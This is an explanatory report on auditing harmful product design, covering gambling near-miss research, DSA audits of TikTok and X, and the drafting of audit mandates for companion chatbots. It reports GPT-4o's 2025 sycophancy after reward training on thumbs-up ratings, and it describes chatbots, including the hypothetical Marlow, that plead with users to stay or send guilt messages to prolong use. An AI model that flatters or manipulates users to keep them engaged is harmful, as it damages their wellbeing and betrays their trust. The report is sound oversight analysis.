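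Replacing a narrow certificate with a vague, broad one could make matters worse. Raji and colleagues point to certificates for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which cover subjects from global warming to executive pay. They warn that such certificates can become "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditor has checked. They recommend precise questions instead, such as whether an advertising platform violates a specific part of the Fair Housing Act.

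### Would people have accepted the product anyway?

Customers who trust a certified product might have trusted it without the certificate. Suppose 74% of customers trust a certified chatbot and 70% would have trusted it anyway. The certificate then raised trust by only 4 percentage points. A critic who claims that the certificate created the trust needs some estimate of how many customers would have trusted the chatbot without it.

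The answer differs across the three disasters. PIP needed certification to sell its implants legally in the EU, so the harm there depended on the certificate. KiK was already Ali Enterprises' main customer when RINA issued its certificate, so the certificate can't explain KiK's earlier orders, although previous audits might. At Rana Plaza, earlier audits may have reassured foreign retailers, but the factory managers ignored a direct warning. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer warned that the building was unsafe. A bank on a lower floor closed, but the managers ordered their workers back inside.

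Like the implants, gaming machines need regulators' approval before a casino can legally offer them. But approval probably has little to do with why people play. Guy told the court that the graphics and the chance of free spins drew her to Dolphin Treasure. Companion chatbots attracted millions of users without any certificate, which suggests the public doesn't need one to accept them either.

Certificates for AI products are therefore more likely to influence courts, regulators and corporate buyers than ordinary users. A hospital or school that must justify a purchase can keep a certificate on file, and its administrators may feel safer approving a product that nobody tested for dependence. This is an inference from the legal cases and the weak results of the trust experiments. Researchers have not measured it.

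California's voluntary scheme may let researchers check whether a narrow certificate lends legitimacy to what it did not test. Once some products have been assessed, researchers could compare how often institutions buy assessed and unassessed products, and how often regulators investigate each. Developers who volunteer will probably be more careful, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the assessment with the quality of the company. Researchers could reduce this problem by following the same products before and after assessment, and by asking buyers which risks they believed the assessor had tested.

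## Can harmful design be measured well enough to audit?

An auditor can test a design for harm only if somebody has worked out what to measure. Gambling researchers have had the longest to work this out. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people playing slot machines, and psychologists have run experiments on the idea since the 1960s but still disagree about whether he was right.

### Do near misses keep people playing?

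In the usual experiment, researchers let people play for a while, then secretly stop the machine from paying and count how many more times they play. Kassinove and Schare did this in 2001 with a simulated four-reel slot machine and real money. Near misses came up on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, depending on the group. After 50 spins, wins and near misses stopped. The 30% group then played 10.3 more spins on average, compared with 5.9 for the 15% group and 6.7 for the 45% group.

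Researchers still cite this, for example in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, as proof that near misses work best at about 30%. But Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, pointed out serious weaknesses. The standard deviation in the 30% group was 11.5 spins, larger than the average. Since nobody can play fewer than zero spins, a few very persistent people probably pulled the average up. The near misses had also stopped by the time the researchers began counting, so it is unclear why they would still have kept people playing.

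In 2003 Côté and colleagues avoided this second problem by continuing to show near misses to one group after the wins stopped. That group played significantly longer than a group that then saw neither. However, the first 48 spins had included 12 near misses and 9 wins, and every win came right after a near miss. Players had therefore seen a win follow 75% of near misses, which gave them a good reason to continue, whereas near misses on casino machines don't predict wins.

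Other experiments have found little or no effect. The first three rows of the table describe studies by Ghezzi, MacLin and Sundali, each with colleagues, and the last describes Pisklak and colleagues' own test.

| What the researchers studied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Simulated slot machines, in three experiments (2006) | The frequency of near misses mattered in only one experiment, where 66% worked best |
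| Three simulated machines with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins (2007) | People played longest at 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant |
| Casino records of 36 people playing electronic roulette (2012) | No evidence that near misses led to longer play or more bets |
| 178 students whose wins gave way to either near misses or less similar losses (2019) | No significant difference in how long they played |

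This last result is weak evidence against the effect. Until the wins stopped, the students paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five, so they made money, unlike gamblers in a casino. Pisklak and colleagues taught eight pigeons that a colored light meant food was coming, and the birds learned this so well that they pecked almost only at that light. But once the food stopped, showing the light on 80% of trials instead of 20% did not keep the pigeons responding any longer. This kind of experiment may therefore miss a real effect, which casts doubt on the negative results as well as the positive ones.

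### Wanting to play and actually playing

Researchers get more consistent results when they ask people how they feel. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, gave 40 volunteers a game with two reels of six symbols each. The player or the computer picked a symbol on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same symbol. The player won on one spin in six, and on two spins in six the matching symbol stopped one place from the payline.

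Players rated near misses as less pleasant than other losses but reported a stronger desire to keep playing after them. Both differences appeared when the players had picked the symbol themselves. In brain scans of 15 other volunteers, near misses activated some of the same areas as wins.

The near misses in this game resemble those that clustering produces, because the symbol appears just off the payline. The desire to continue rose mainly when the symbol passed through the payline and stopped just beyond it, not when it stopped just short. A limit like Ontario's does not distinguish between the two, so two reels with the same near-miss ratio could affect players differently.

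Later experiments partly confirmed these findings. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, again found that near misses made people want to continue. They also made people play faster and bet more on the next spin. But players found near misses more pleasant than other losses, the opposite of the earlier result. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) published these preregistered experiments in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*.

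A stronger urge to gamble does not always lead to more gambling. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, had 138 people play scratch cards and then choose between keeping their winnings and risking all of them on another card. Near misses increased that urge but not the number of people who bought another card.

Reviewers have read this evidence differently. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, examined 51 studies, most of them on near misses. Three found that near misses led to longer sessions, and three found no effect on how many times people gambled. Of three that measured the next bet, one found an increase, one a decrease and one no change. Barton and colleagues still thought the evidence justified Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near misses. Two of the three studies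 that found longer sessions were by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues, so the evidence for longer play is weaker than the count suggests.

An auditor can calculate a machine's near-miss ratio exactly and report that near misses tend to make people want to keep playing. But no experiment has established how much more money people lose on a reel with a ratio of 10 than on one with a ratio of 2, so the auditor can't calculate the difference.

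### Losses that players remember as wins

The evidence on losses disguised as wins is more consistent. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 gamblers played two sessions of 200 spins on a realistic simulator. Each session had 28 real wins, 28 losses disguised as wins and 144 ordinary losses. The simulator showed the same winning animations in both sessions but played winning sounds in only one.

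Afterward, the gamblers estimated how many times they had won more than they bet. The average answer was 36 with sound and 33 without, although the correct number was 28 both times. The sounds therefore explain about three of the eight extra wins people remembered. The animations may explain some of the rest, but the researchers never turned them off, so they couldn't test this.

Dixon and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of excitement. It rose more when the sound was on, but the sound made no difference to the gamblers' heart rates, so physical signs don't always agree. An earlier experiment with beginners, described in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, found that their skin responded as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins.

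Banning winning sounds and animations may not be enough to stop players from mistaking a net loss for a win. Chen, Eben and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Winning or Losing?*, used an online card game that had neither. People usually move on faster after a loss than after a win, so the researchers timed how quickly players confirmed each result. Players took longer after getting back part of their bet than after losing all of it, even when the partial return left them with a bigger loss. They seemed to judge the result by the matching pictures on the cards rather than by the money. In the third experiment, the difference was smaller and statistically reliable only among players who remembered the prizes correctly.

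A negative sound might help. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) found that when the machine played one for disguised losses, people reacted to them more as they did to ordinary losses.

A laboratory could easily turn the experiment by Dixon and colleagues into an audit by asking a group of players how often they had won and comparing their answers with the machine's record. How much evidence the auditor would need depends on what the rule forbids. A large enough gap between the answers and the record would be good evidence that a machine violates a rule against misleading displays. The same gap would not be enough if the rule forbids only designs that make people lose more money, because people can misremember their wins without gambling more than they otherwise would.

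### The chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's tests even though it flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and started withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

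Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as math, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product.

OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but managers released it because users liked it.

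OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training change that rewarded the model for answers users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

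The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this because OpenAI trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then treated those ratings as a sign that the model was ready. Similarly, a laboratory tests a clustered slot machine against the machine's own design.

OpenAI said it would add flattery tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. A flattery test would probably have caught the April update, since the problem was visible in individual answers. It would be less likely to detect that people were slowly coming to depend on a chatbot.

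### Tests for manipulative behavior

An earlier and broader test, *DarkBench* (2025), looks for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own interests. Its 660 prompts cover six categories, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. The researchers sent these prompts to 14 models and had another AI model judge the answers.

The judge found dark patterns in about half of the conversations, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke this behavior, so the rate in ordinary conversations could be much lower. Companies have also replaced the models tested in early 2025, so an auditor can't use the old scores to judge how the chatbots of late 2026 behave.

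Newer tests use longer conversations. *AI Watchdog* describes ImpactBench, in which a simulated user talks to a chatbot over many turns. The test is meant to measure what happens to the user as well as what the chatbot writes. Another project simulated more than 157,000 turns based on documented cases of harm and found systematic safety failures linked to depression, addiction and suicide.

Simulations let researchers study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, and repeat the tests whenever a company updates its model. However, the simulated user is usually another AI model, which doesn't experience harms such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. Researchers would have to compare the simulated user's reactions with those of real users before an auditor could treat them as evidence of how many people a product harms.

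### What happens to people who use chatbots?

Experiments with people have found both benefits and possible harms. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in a control group, so the chatbot doesn't explain the whole improvement, but on most days the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group. The researchers analyzed only people who completed all seven days. This excluded anyone who disliked the chatbot and quit, which may have made the results look better.

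OpenAI and MIT ran a longer experiment with 981 people over four weeks, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

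People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare versions of ChatGPT but not test whether using it at all was harmful.

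Assigning people a voice chatbot instead of a text one seemed to reduce their loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Assigning them personal conversations instead of open-ended ones made them slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. An auditor who measured only loneliness would therefore rank these two kinds of conversation in the opposite order from one who measured only dependence.

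In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers preregistered their questions, which made it harder to choose a convenient outcome afterward. But they paid each participant $100 for completing the study. This gave everyone a reason to keep using the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how well the product would have held their attention without the payment.

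### Three things an auditor could measure

"Harmful design" can mean a feature of the product, the objective the company optimizes it for, or its effect on users. An auditor needs a different method and different access to measure each.

| What the auditor measures | Example for a slot machine | Example for a chatbot | Access needed for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | How often the top symbol stops beside the payline | How often the chatbot urges people to stay when they say goodbye | Ordinary accounts, including some with a long history |
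| Objective | How managers choose between two versions of a game | The rewards used in training and the results that decide a release | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Effect | How much longer people play than on an evenly weighted reel | Whether users become more dependent than users of another version | Volunteers, usage records and the ability to assign versions at random |

#### Features

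Features are the easiest to measure, although for a chatbot the result is only an estimate. If the chatbot urges the user to stay in 10 of 1,000 goodbyes, the estimated rate is 1%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

The AI judge can cause a larger error. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies to goodbyes urge the person to stay. The judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. It would flag 6.7% of all replies, more than three times the true rate. The tester can correct for this by having people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including replies it did not flag.

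Developers can game a published test by training a model on its prompts. DarkBench's 660 prompts are public, so a better score might mean only that the model has learned to handle those prompts. Auditors can write new prompts for each test, but a developer could still replace a chatbot's pleas for users to stay with a feature nobody is measuring, such as a story that always stops at an exciting moment.

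Deciding whether a feature is harmful can also be difficult. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a definition of attention-capturing designs as those that maximize use "against the person's will". One person may welcome a daily reminder to practice Spanish, while another may struggle to ignore it. An auditor can count the reminders without talking to either person, but can't tell whether the definition applies without asking them what they wanted.

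#### Objectives

To find out what a company optimizes a chatbot for, an auditor would read the list of training rewards and their weights, and ask which results managers use to approve a release. In April 2025, OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and its chatbot flattered users. Outsiders could have seen the flattery for themselves, but they could only have guessed at the cause if OpenAI had not told them.

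An auditor may learn more from a company's past decisions than from its written policy. Suppose a company claims to put users' satisfaction ahead of the time they spend. The auditor finds 12 A/B tests in which one version had higher satisfaction and the other kept people talking longer. If the company released the version with longer conversations in 11 of them, its claim would be hard to believe. Coin flips would favor that version at least 11 times only about 0.3% of the time. The managers might have had other reasons, such as cost or safety, so the auditor should ask about each decision before drawing a conclusion.

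A company can hide an objective by giving it a better-sounding name. It might track "returning satisfied users" instead of hours, which could reward many of the same designs. Managers could also agree on their real priorities in conversation and leave them out of the records.

Even an honest answer about a product's objective doesn't establish whether the product is harmful. Rewarding responses that got a thumbs-up probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, though the objective sounds reasonable. A company that tries to increase the time people spend on a language course may do so by making the course more useful. Auditors can use the objective to decide which harms to look for, but they still have to check whether the product causes them.

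#### Effects

Effects on users matter most, and they take the longest to measure. The best method is to assign people at random to two versions of a product and compare the two groups after weeks or months. Without random assignment, an auditor can't easily tell whether the product made people lonely or attracted people who were already lonely.

Detecting small effects requires large experiments. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. A difference of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, and a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,400. The experiment by OpenAI and MIT divided 981 people among three ways of using ChatGPT, so it could reliably detect a difference between any two of them only if it was about 0.22 standard deviations or more.

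Rare harms are even easier to miss. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent within a month, a study of 981 people would have about a 37% chance of including no such user.

AI companies are much better placed to solve this problem than casino researchers were. A company that already gives different versions to thousands of users could ask some of them, with their consent, to complete a short questionnaire about sleep, loneliness and dependence. An outside auditor could not easily recruit so many people, and would need the company to assign the versions and share the usage records, at least in a form that protected privacy.

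An auditor could ask people in advance how long they want to spend with the chatbot each evening and compare their answers with the usage records. If one version regularly kept people an hour past their own limit and the other did not, taste would not easily explain the difference. Asking people whether the chatbot manipulates them would not be enough. *AI Watchdog* notes that people who recognize a manipulative design still report that it influences them.

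A company that controls an experiment has many ways to get a favorable result. It could stop after a week, measure people's mood immediately after a pleasant chat, leave out those who quit, or recruit only people with busy social lives. It could also test a milder version than the one it sells. An auditor can prevent some of this by registering the experiment's length, participants and outcome measures in advance and checking that both versions tested match real products.

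### A chatbot that passes on the first day

A product could pass a test of single replies and still harm people over a month. Suppose a rule bars a companion chatbot from urging users to stay after more than 2% of goodbyes. A tester opens 1,000 new accounts, says goodbye once from each and gets 10 pleas to stay. The rate is 1%, so the chatbot passes.

But this chatbot remembers its users. It learned in training that regular users give higher ratings to replies that sound attached to them, so after ten days of conversation it responds to 20% of goodbyes by urging the user to stay. Someone who says goodbye five times a day would be urged to stay an average of 0.5 times in the first ten days and 20 times in the next twenty days.

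Researchers then give the chatbot to 1,000 volunteers for 30 days, blocking the pleas for a randomly chosen half. At the end, the volunteers complete a questionnaire that scores dependence from 1 to 5. The average is 2.2 for people who received the pleas and 2.0 for the others. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.1 to 0.3. The pleas very probably increased dependence, but only modestly on average.

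The single-reply test was accurate for new accounts, but people become dependent on a chatbot through repeated use. Now that the experiment has revealed the problem, the tester can repeat the goodbye test with accounts that have a month of history. This would take much less work than another experiment with 1,000 people, and the tester could repeat the test after every update.

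## How could an audit mandate bring the design into scope?

An auditor will repeat the goodbye test on month-old accounts only if someone requires it or pays for it. An audit mandate is a law, rule or contract that requires an audit and sets its scope, so the mandate's wording affects whether auditors examine a product's design or only the parts that are easy to test.

### What existing laws make auditors examine

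The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to requiring an outside audit of harmful design. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against those risks. Under Article 37, each company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance with these duties.

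The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of each "high-risk" system, a check that the system meets the law's requirements before anyone sells it. Most providers may carry out this check themselves under Article 43, but some systems need a notified body, an independent organization appointed by a member state. The high-risk uses that Verma and colleagues list include hiring, education, healthcare and policing, but not companionship. A company could therefore normally sell a companion chatbot without a conformity assessment.

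Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. It singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last mainly concerns attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a chatbot that is merely hard to leave fits it poorly.

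California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but neither requires an outside audit. California defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot made 500,000 people lose sleep, California's law would not apply, because no single incident would have harmed them all.

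| Mandate | Clause | What it covers | Who examines it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Articles 34, 35 and 37 | The platform's compliance, including how it assesses and reduces harm from its design | An auditor hired by the platform | In force; companies published audit reports in 2024 and 2025 |
| AI Act, conformity assessment | Article 43 | A high-risk system and its documentation | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Act in force since August 2024; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties due in August 2026 |
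| AI Act, code of practice | Safety and security chapter, under Article 55 | The most capable general-purpose models | The developer and, in many cases, outside evaluators | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| SB 53 | Section 22757.12, California Business and Professions Code | The developer's plan for catastrophic risks | The developer, which must describe its use of outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
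| RAISE Act | Article 44-B, New York General Business Law | A similar plan | The developer | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### TikTok and the limits of a wide mandate

TikTok's "For You" feed uses an AI recommender system to choose which video to show next. Under the EU's detailed audit rules, auditors must analyze whether a platform has assessed its risks diligently and whether its safeguards work. Formally, TikTok's auditor therefore had to consider whether the feed was addictive.

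The accounting firm KPMG carried out TikTok's first audit, published at the end of 2024. According to Holznagel (2025) in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, KPMG reached no conclusion on whether TikTok had properly assessed its risks or reduced them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, was already investigating TikTok. An industry group that includes KPMG had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen.

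The Commission announced its own view on February 6, 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. It issued findings on the protection of minors in July. In November, it issued *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

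| Question | KPMG's first audit | The Commission's preliminary findings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did TikTok properly assess the risks of its design? | No conclusion | No. It disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it |
| Do its safeguards work? | No conclusion | Apparently not. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up |
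| Did it deal adequately with rabbit holes? | No conclusion | No, in both its risk assessment and its safeguards |

KPMG didn't approve TikTok's design, so this is not a case of an auditor passing a harmful product. But anyone who hoped to learn from the audit whether the app was addictive learned nothing. The scope of the law was not the obstacle, because the Commission based its February and November findings on the same two articles that KPMG left without a conclusion, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

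Lack of access doesn't fully explain the difference either. The Commission used TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and Article 37 gives auditors a right to all relevant data. The Commission did have more time and interviewed experts on behavioral addiction, but an auditor could have hired such experts too.

The findings are still preliminary. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and it may examine the Commission's files and reply before any decision. In its case against X, the Commission took 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision. At the same pace, it would rule on the February findings in about July 2027.

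The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) put TikTok's turnover at more than €30 billion, which would make the maximum more than €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker describes the limit as 6% of the turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which would make the maximum much higher.

#### An auditor who did reach a conclusion

Auditors can reach conclusions during an investigation, as X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did. It reported that X had failed to comply with parts of Articles 34 and 35, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert (2025) describes these events in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic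 risk enforcement?* and asks whether audit capture has already set in.

Albert also reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked for a documented risk assessment and for safeguards linked to each risk. In its risk assessment, YouTube considered whether the platform's design could contribute to behavioral addiction in children, and both the assessment and the audit mentioned tools for limiting screen time. But the assessment did not explain whether the tools reduced the risk, according to the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

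Auditors showed a similar preference for what is easy to check in the second round. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 87% of conclusions on keeping risk-assessment records were fully positive, compared with 30% of those on reducing the risks. Auditors reached no conclusion on risk reduction in 17% of cases.

The same analysis has a more encouraging example. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and one auditor issued a negative opinion on a platform, which KPMG does not name, partly because of its infinite scroll. Auditors can evidently judge a design when the duty they are checking is about design and they are willing to reach a conclusion.

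### Drafting choices

The German Marshall Fund's paper on audit-washing argues that any audit regime must settle who conducts the audit, what they examine, why and how. The DSA is fairly clear about who, what and why, but leaves much of the how to auditors and the companies that hire them. The seven choices below would make it harder for an auditor to miss or avoid the design, though each has a drawback.

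#### Name the harm before the test

If lawmakers base an audit mandate on an available test, auditors may never look for harms that the test can't detect. New York City's hiring law began with selection ratios and left out whether the tools choose good workers. A mandate for a social media app could instead begin by naming the harm as "use that people try and fail to control", then require auditors to explain how each test relates to it.

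Companies object that addictive design is too vague a harm. The DSA neither bans nor defines it, and the term "behavioural addictions" appears only in the introductory recitals, which have no formal legal force. In *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May complains that high engagement seems to become addiction whenever the Commission decides it does.

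This objection is strong against fining a company under an unclear rule but weaker against auditing, because a company can measure how often minors use its app after midnight and report the figure before anyone sets a limit.

Regulators can also make the standard clearer without fixing every detail in law. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, for example, cover interface design and recommender systems. The guidelines are not binding, but *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) suggests that auditors could use them as "comply or explain" benchmarks. A company would then have to follow each guideline or justify its own approach.

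#### Audit the product people use

Auditors who rely on a company's account of its product can repeat the company's mistakes. TikTok tells users why it recommends each video. Researchers created accounts that had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed them. An auditor who only compared TikTok's explanations with its internal documents could have missed this.

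*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment and examines first-round DSA audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard that borrows its methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting records and interviewing managers. The paper proposes that auditors also simulate users who behave in chosen ways and record what the system recommends to them.

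Such tests cost more than reading documents, and small choices can change the result. An account used for ten minutes of viewing may get different videos from one used for three hours. The company can reasonably complain if the auditor picks an unusual account and treats it as typical. The mandate should therefore require the auditor to test several kinds of account, including long-standing ones, and publish how it used them.

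A small company that builds an app on another company's model may not be able to show auditors how the model works. The company can still let them test the app, since it controls the instructions, notifications and payment system.

#### Disclose what the company optimizes for

The DSA already requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems. The accounting firm EY checked that the parameters in YouTube's code matched those on its public website. Such a check can expose a false description, but it doesn't show whether the system's goal is harmful. KPMG's analysis found that many platforms still gave too little detail about each parameter's weight.

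A mandate could give auditors the right to see the company's training rewards and release criteria. The public would get a short description of them, such as "we choose versions that increase weekly minutes per user".

Companies will say that exact weights are trade secrets and would help spammers game the system, which is a good reason to show the weights only to auditors. Managers have to decide which version of a system to release, so the auditor can ask for the figures they looked at, even if the company says the system combines thousands of signals and has no single objective.

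#### Take the scope out of the company's hands

In the DSA audits, companies helped decide what compliance meant. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and it treated the definition of ambiguous terms as Meta's responsibility. X was also responsible for determining which obligations applied to it, according to its second audit report (X, 2025).

A regulator could set a minimum scope for the audit and choose the auditor. The company could correct factual errors and object to irrelevant tests, but it could not remove a subject from the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they find an unexpected problem.

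All this would need public money and expert staff. The regulator may also choose badly, as Nevada's did with clustering. Holznagel sees some value in having companies, auditors and regulators each interpret the law, because their disagreements can help settle what it requires. A fixed minimum that can be added to keeps some of that benefit while preventing the company from narrowing the audit.

#### Print the exclusions on the certificate

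An overall verdict may not show what auditors examined. In the second round of DSA audits, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive. Google objected in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) that a single negative finding, perhaps about the company's documentation, makes the overall opinion negative.

Auditors also responded differently to Commission investigations. X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

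A certificate should therefore list each subject with one of four results: passed, failed, examined without a conclusion, or not examined. TikTok's first audit would then have shown "no conclusion" beside the risks of its design and given the reason. The list would mainly help courts and institutional buyers, since labels seem to have little effect on customers. Companies may fairly object to an endless list of exclusions, so the regulator could limit the list to harms named in the mandate and harms that users have reported.

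#### Let incidents reopen the scope

EU audit rules already require auditors to test algorithms when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel thinks an official investigation should help create such doubts, but KPMG and other auditors treated the investigations as a reason to withhold a conclusion. A mandate could prevent this by requiring auditors to examine the subject of an investigation or serious incident, even if it was outside the original scope.

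Companies must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on risk. The Commission began investigating whether TikTok had assessed the addictive effects of a program that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok then withdrew the program. But in at least three first-round audits of other services, the auditors only recommended clearer policies on when to make these assessments.

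A numerical trigger would be harder to ignore, but any number has drawbacks. If 20 credible reports of the same harm reopened an audit, a service with 60 million users would reach that number much sooner than one with 400,000, even if the smaller service were more dangerous. With a trigger of five reports per million users, the smaller service would face a review after two reports and the larger one only after 300. A mandate could require a review when either threshold is reached, but companies would then face more reviews over false or unrelated complaints.

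#### Limit legal protection to what auditors tested

Passing a privacy audit shouldn't protect a company from a lawsuit over dependence, though the early version of California's SB 813 might have allowed this. The mandate can tie any protection to a particular harm, product version and test period. Companies would then gain less from volunteering for an audit, but they would have a reason to ask for wider ones.

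But a harm can't always be traced to a single behavior. If a user became depressed after a chatbot both flattered them and kept them awake, and the auditor had tested only for flattery, a court would have to decide which behavior caused the depression. The mandate could let the court apply ordinary law in such cases instead of requiring it to presume that the company took reasonable care.

### A mandate for a companion chatbot

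A hypothetical companion chatbot called Marlow shows how these choices work together. Lawmakers are worried about privacy and discrimination, so they write a short mandate.

1. Once a year, the company must have an outside auditor test Marlow for leaks of personal data and for equal quality of service to men and women.
2. The company must give the auditor a copy of the model.
3. The company and the auditor will agree on the remaining details.
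4. If Marlow passes, the company may advertise it as "independently audited".
5. In a lawsuit, the court must presume that the company took reasonable care of Marlow's users if Marlow passed.

Marlow passes the audit. The auditor fails in all 2,000 attempts to extract other people's data, and reviewers rate 91% of Marlow's answers to men and 92% of its answers to women as helpful.

But the company trained Marlow to increase the time people spend with it each week. Late in the evening, Marlow tells stories that stop at an exciting moment. If someone logs off, the app sends a message saying that Marlow is lonely. The company's own A/B test found that these features made more people stay up later than they wanted, and managers released them because they increased use.

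The auditor saw none of this because the messages come from the app, not from the copy of the model, and neither test concerns how long people stay. If a user who has lost months of sleep sues, the court will start by presuming that the company took reasonable care.

#### The redraft

| Subject | Narrow mandate | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Data leaks and unequal service | "The auditor must also test for loss of control, meaning that a person stays past a bedtime they set in advance on at least 10 of the last 30 nights of a 60-day test." |
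| Product | A copy of the model | "The auditor must test the app as sold, including its memory, messages and payments, with new and long-standing accounts." |
| Objective | Nothing | "The company must disclose its training rewards, the results it used to approve each release and all A/B tests from the past two years." |
| Scope | Agreed between company and auditor | "The regulator appoints the auditor and sets the minimum scope. The auditor may add to it. The company may not remove anything." |
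| Certificate | "Independently audited" | "The certificate must state what passed, what failed, what remains uncertain and what nobody examined." |
| Incidents | Nothing | "A death, 20 credible reports or five per million users in three months will reopen the audit if they concern a harm it did not cover." |
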